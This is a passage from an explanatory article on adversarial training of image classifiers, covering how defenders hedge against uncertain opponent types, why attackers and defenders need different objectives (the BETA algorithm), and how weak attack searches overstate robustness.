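A defender who is unsure of the opponent's type can hedge by adding tables to U. For example, adding the semantic table to the anti-semantic one protects against either type, but still assumes that the opponent sticks to one type of target. Adding the adversary's table removes that assumption but brings back the full loss of accuracy from adversarial training. The best rule can change abruptly when a table is added. In the cat, dog and truck example, as soon as U includes the semantic opponent, the rule that separates cats from dogs gets only one class out of three right in the worst case,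 and the rule that gives up on dogs becomes the better choice. With real images the change would probably be more gradual, because only some cats are close to the dogs.

### Finding the opponent's best move

All of this depends on predicting how the opponent will alter an image, and even the usual method of searching for that alteration is flawed. In standard adversarial training, the adversary and the defender optimise the same loss, such as cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a proof that they must optimise different objectives if training is to keep its guarantees about classification error.

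Suppose one move leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes with 0.30 each, while another leaves the correct class with 0.45 and one wrong class with 0.55. The first move has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first and fail. The proposed training algorithm, BETA, avoids this by giving the adversary its own objective, and its robustness on CIFAR-10 is competitive with that of existing methods. The game is non-zero-sum only in the technical sense that the two sides optimise different objectives. The adversary still wants any error, whereas Ehrenberg and colleagues give the opponent different goals.

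Weak searches for attacks can also make classifiers look more robust than they are when opponents have narrow goals. In 2025, Geary and colleagues tested strategic responses to several types of classifier and found that gradient descent consistently missed people who could have changed their outcome and whom the team's own search identified. Classifiers trained against the stronger search were also more robust. The accuracies that Ehrenberg and colleagues report are upper limits, because the simulated attacks behind them may miss changes that would succeed. A stronger attack could increase or reduce the six-point advantage of strategic training, as AutoAttack changed the comparison between MMA training and training with a fixed radius. There does not yet seem to be an independent replication that would settle this.
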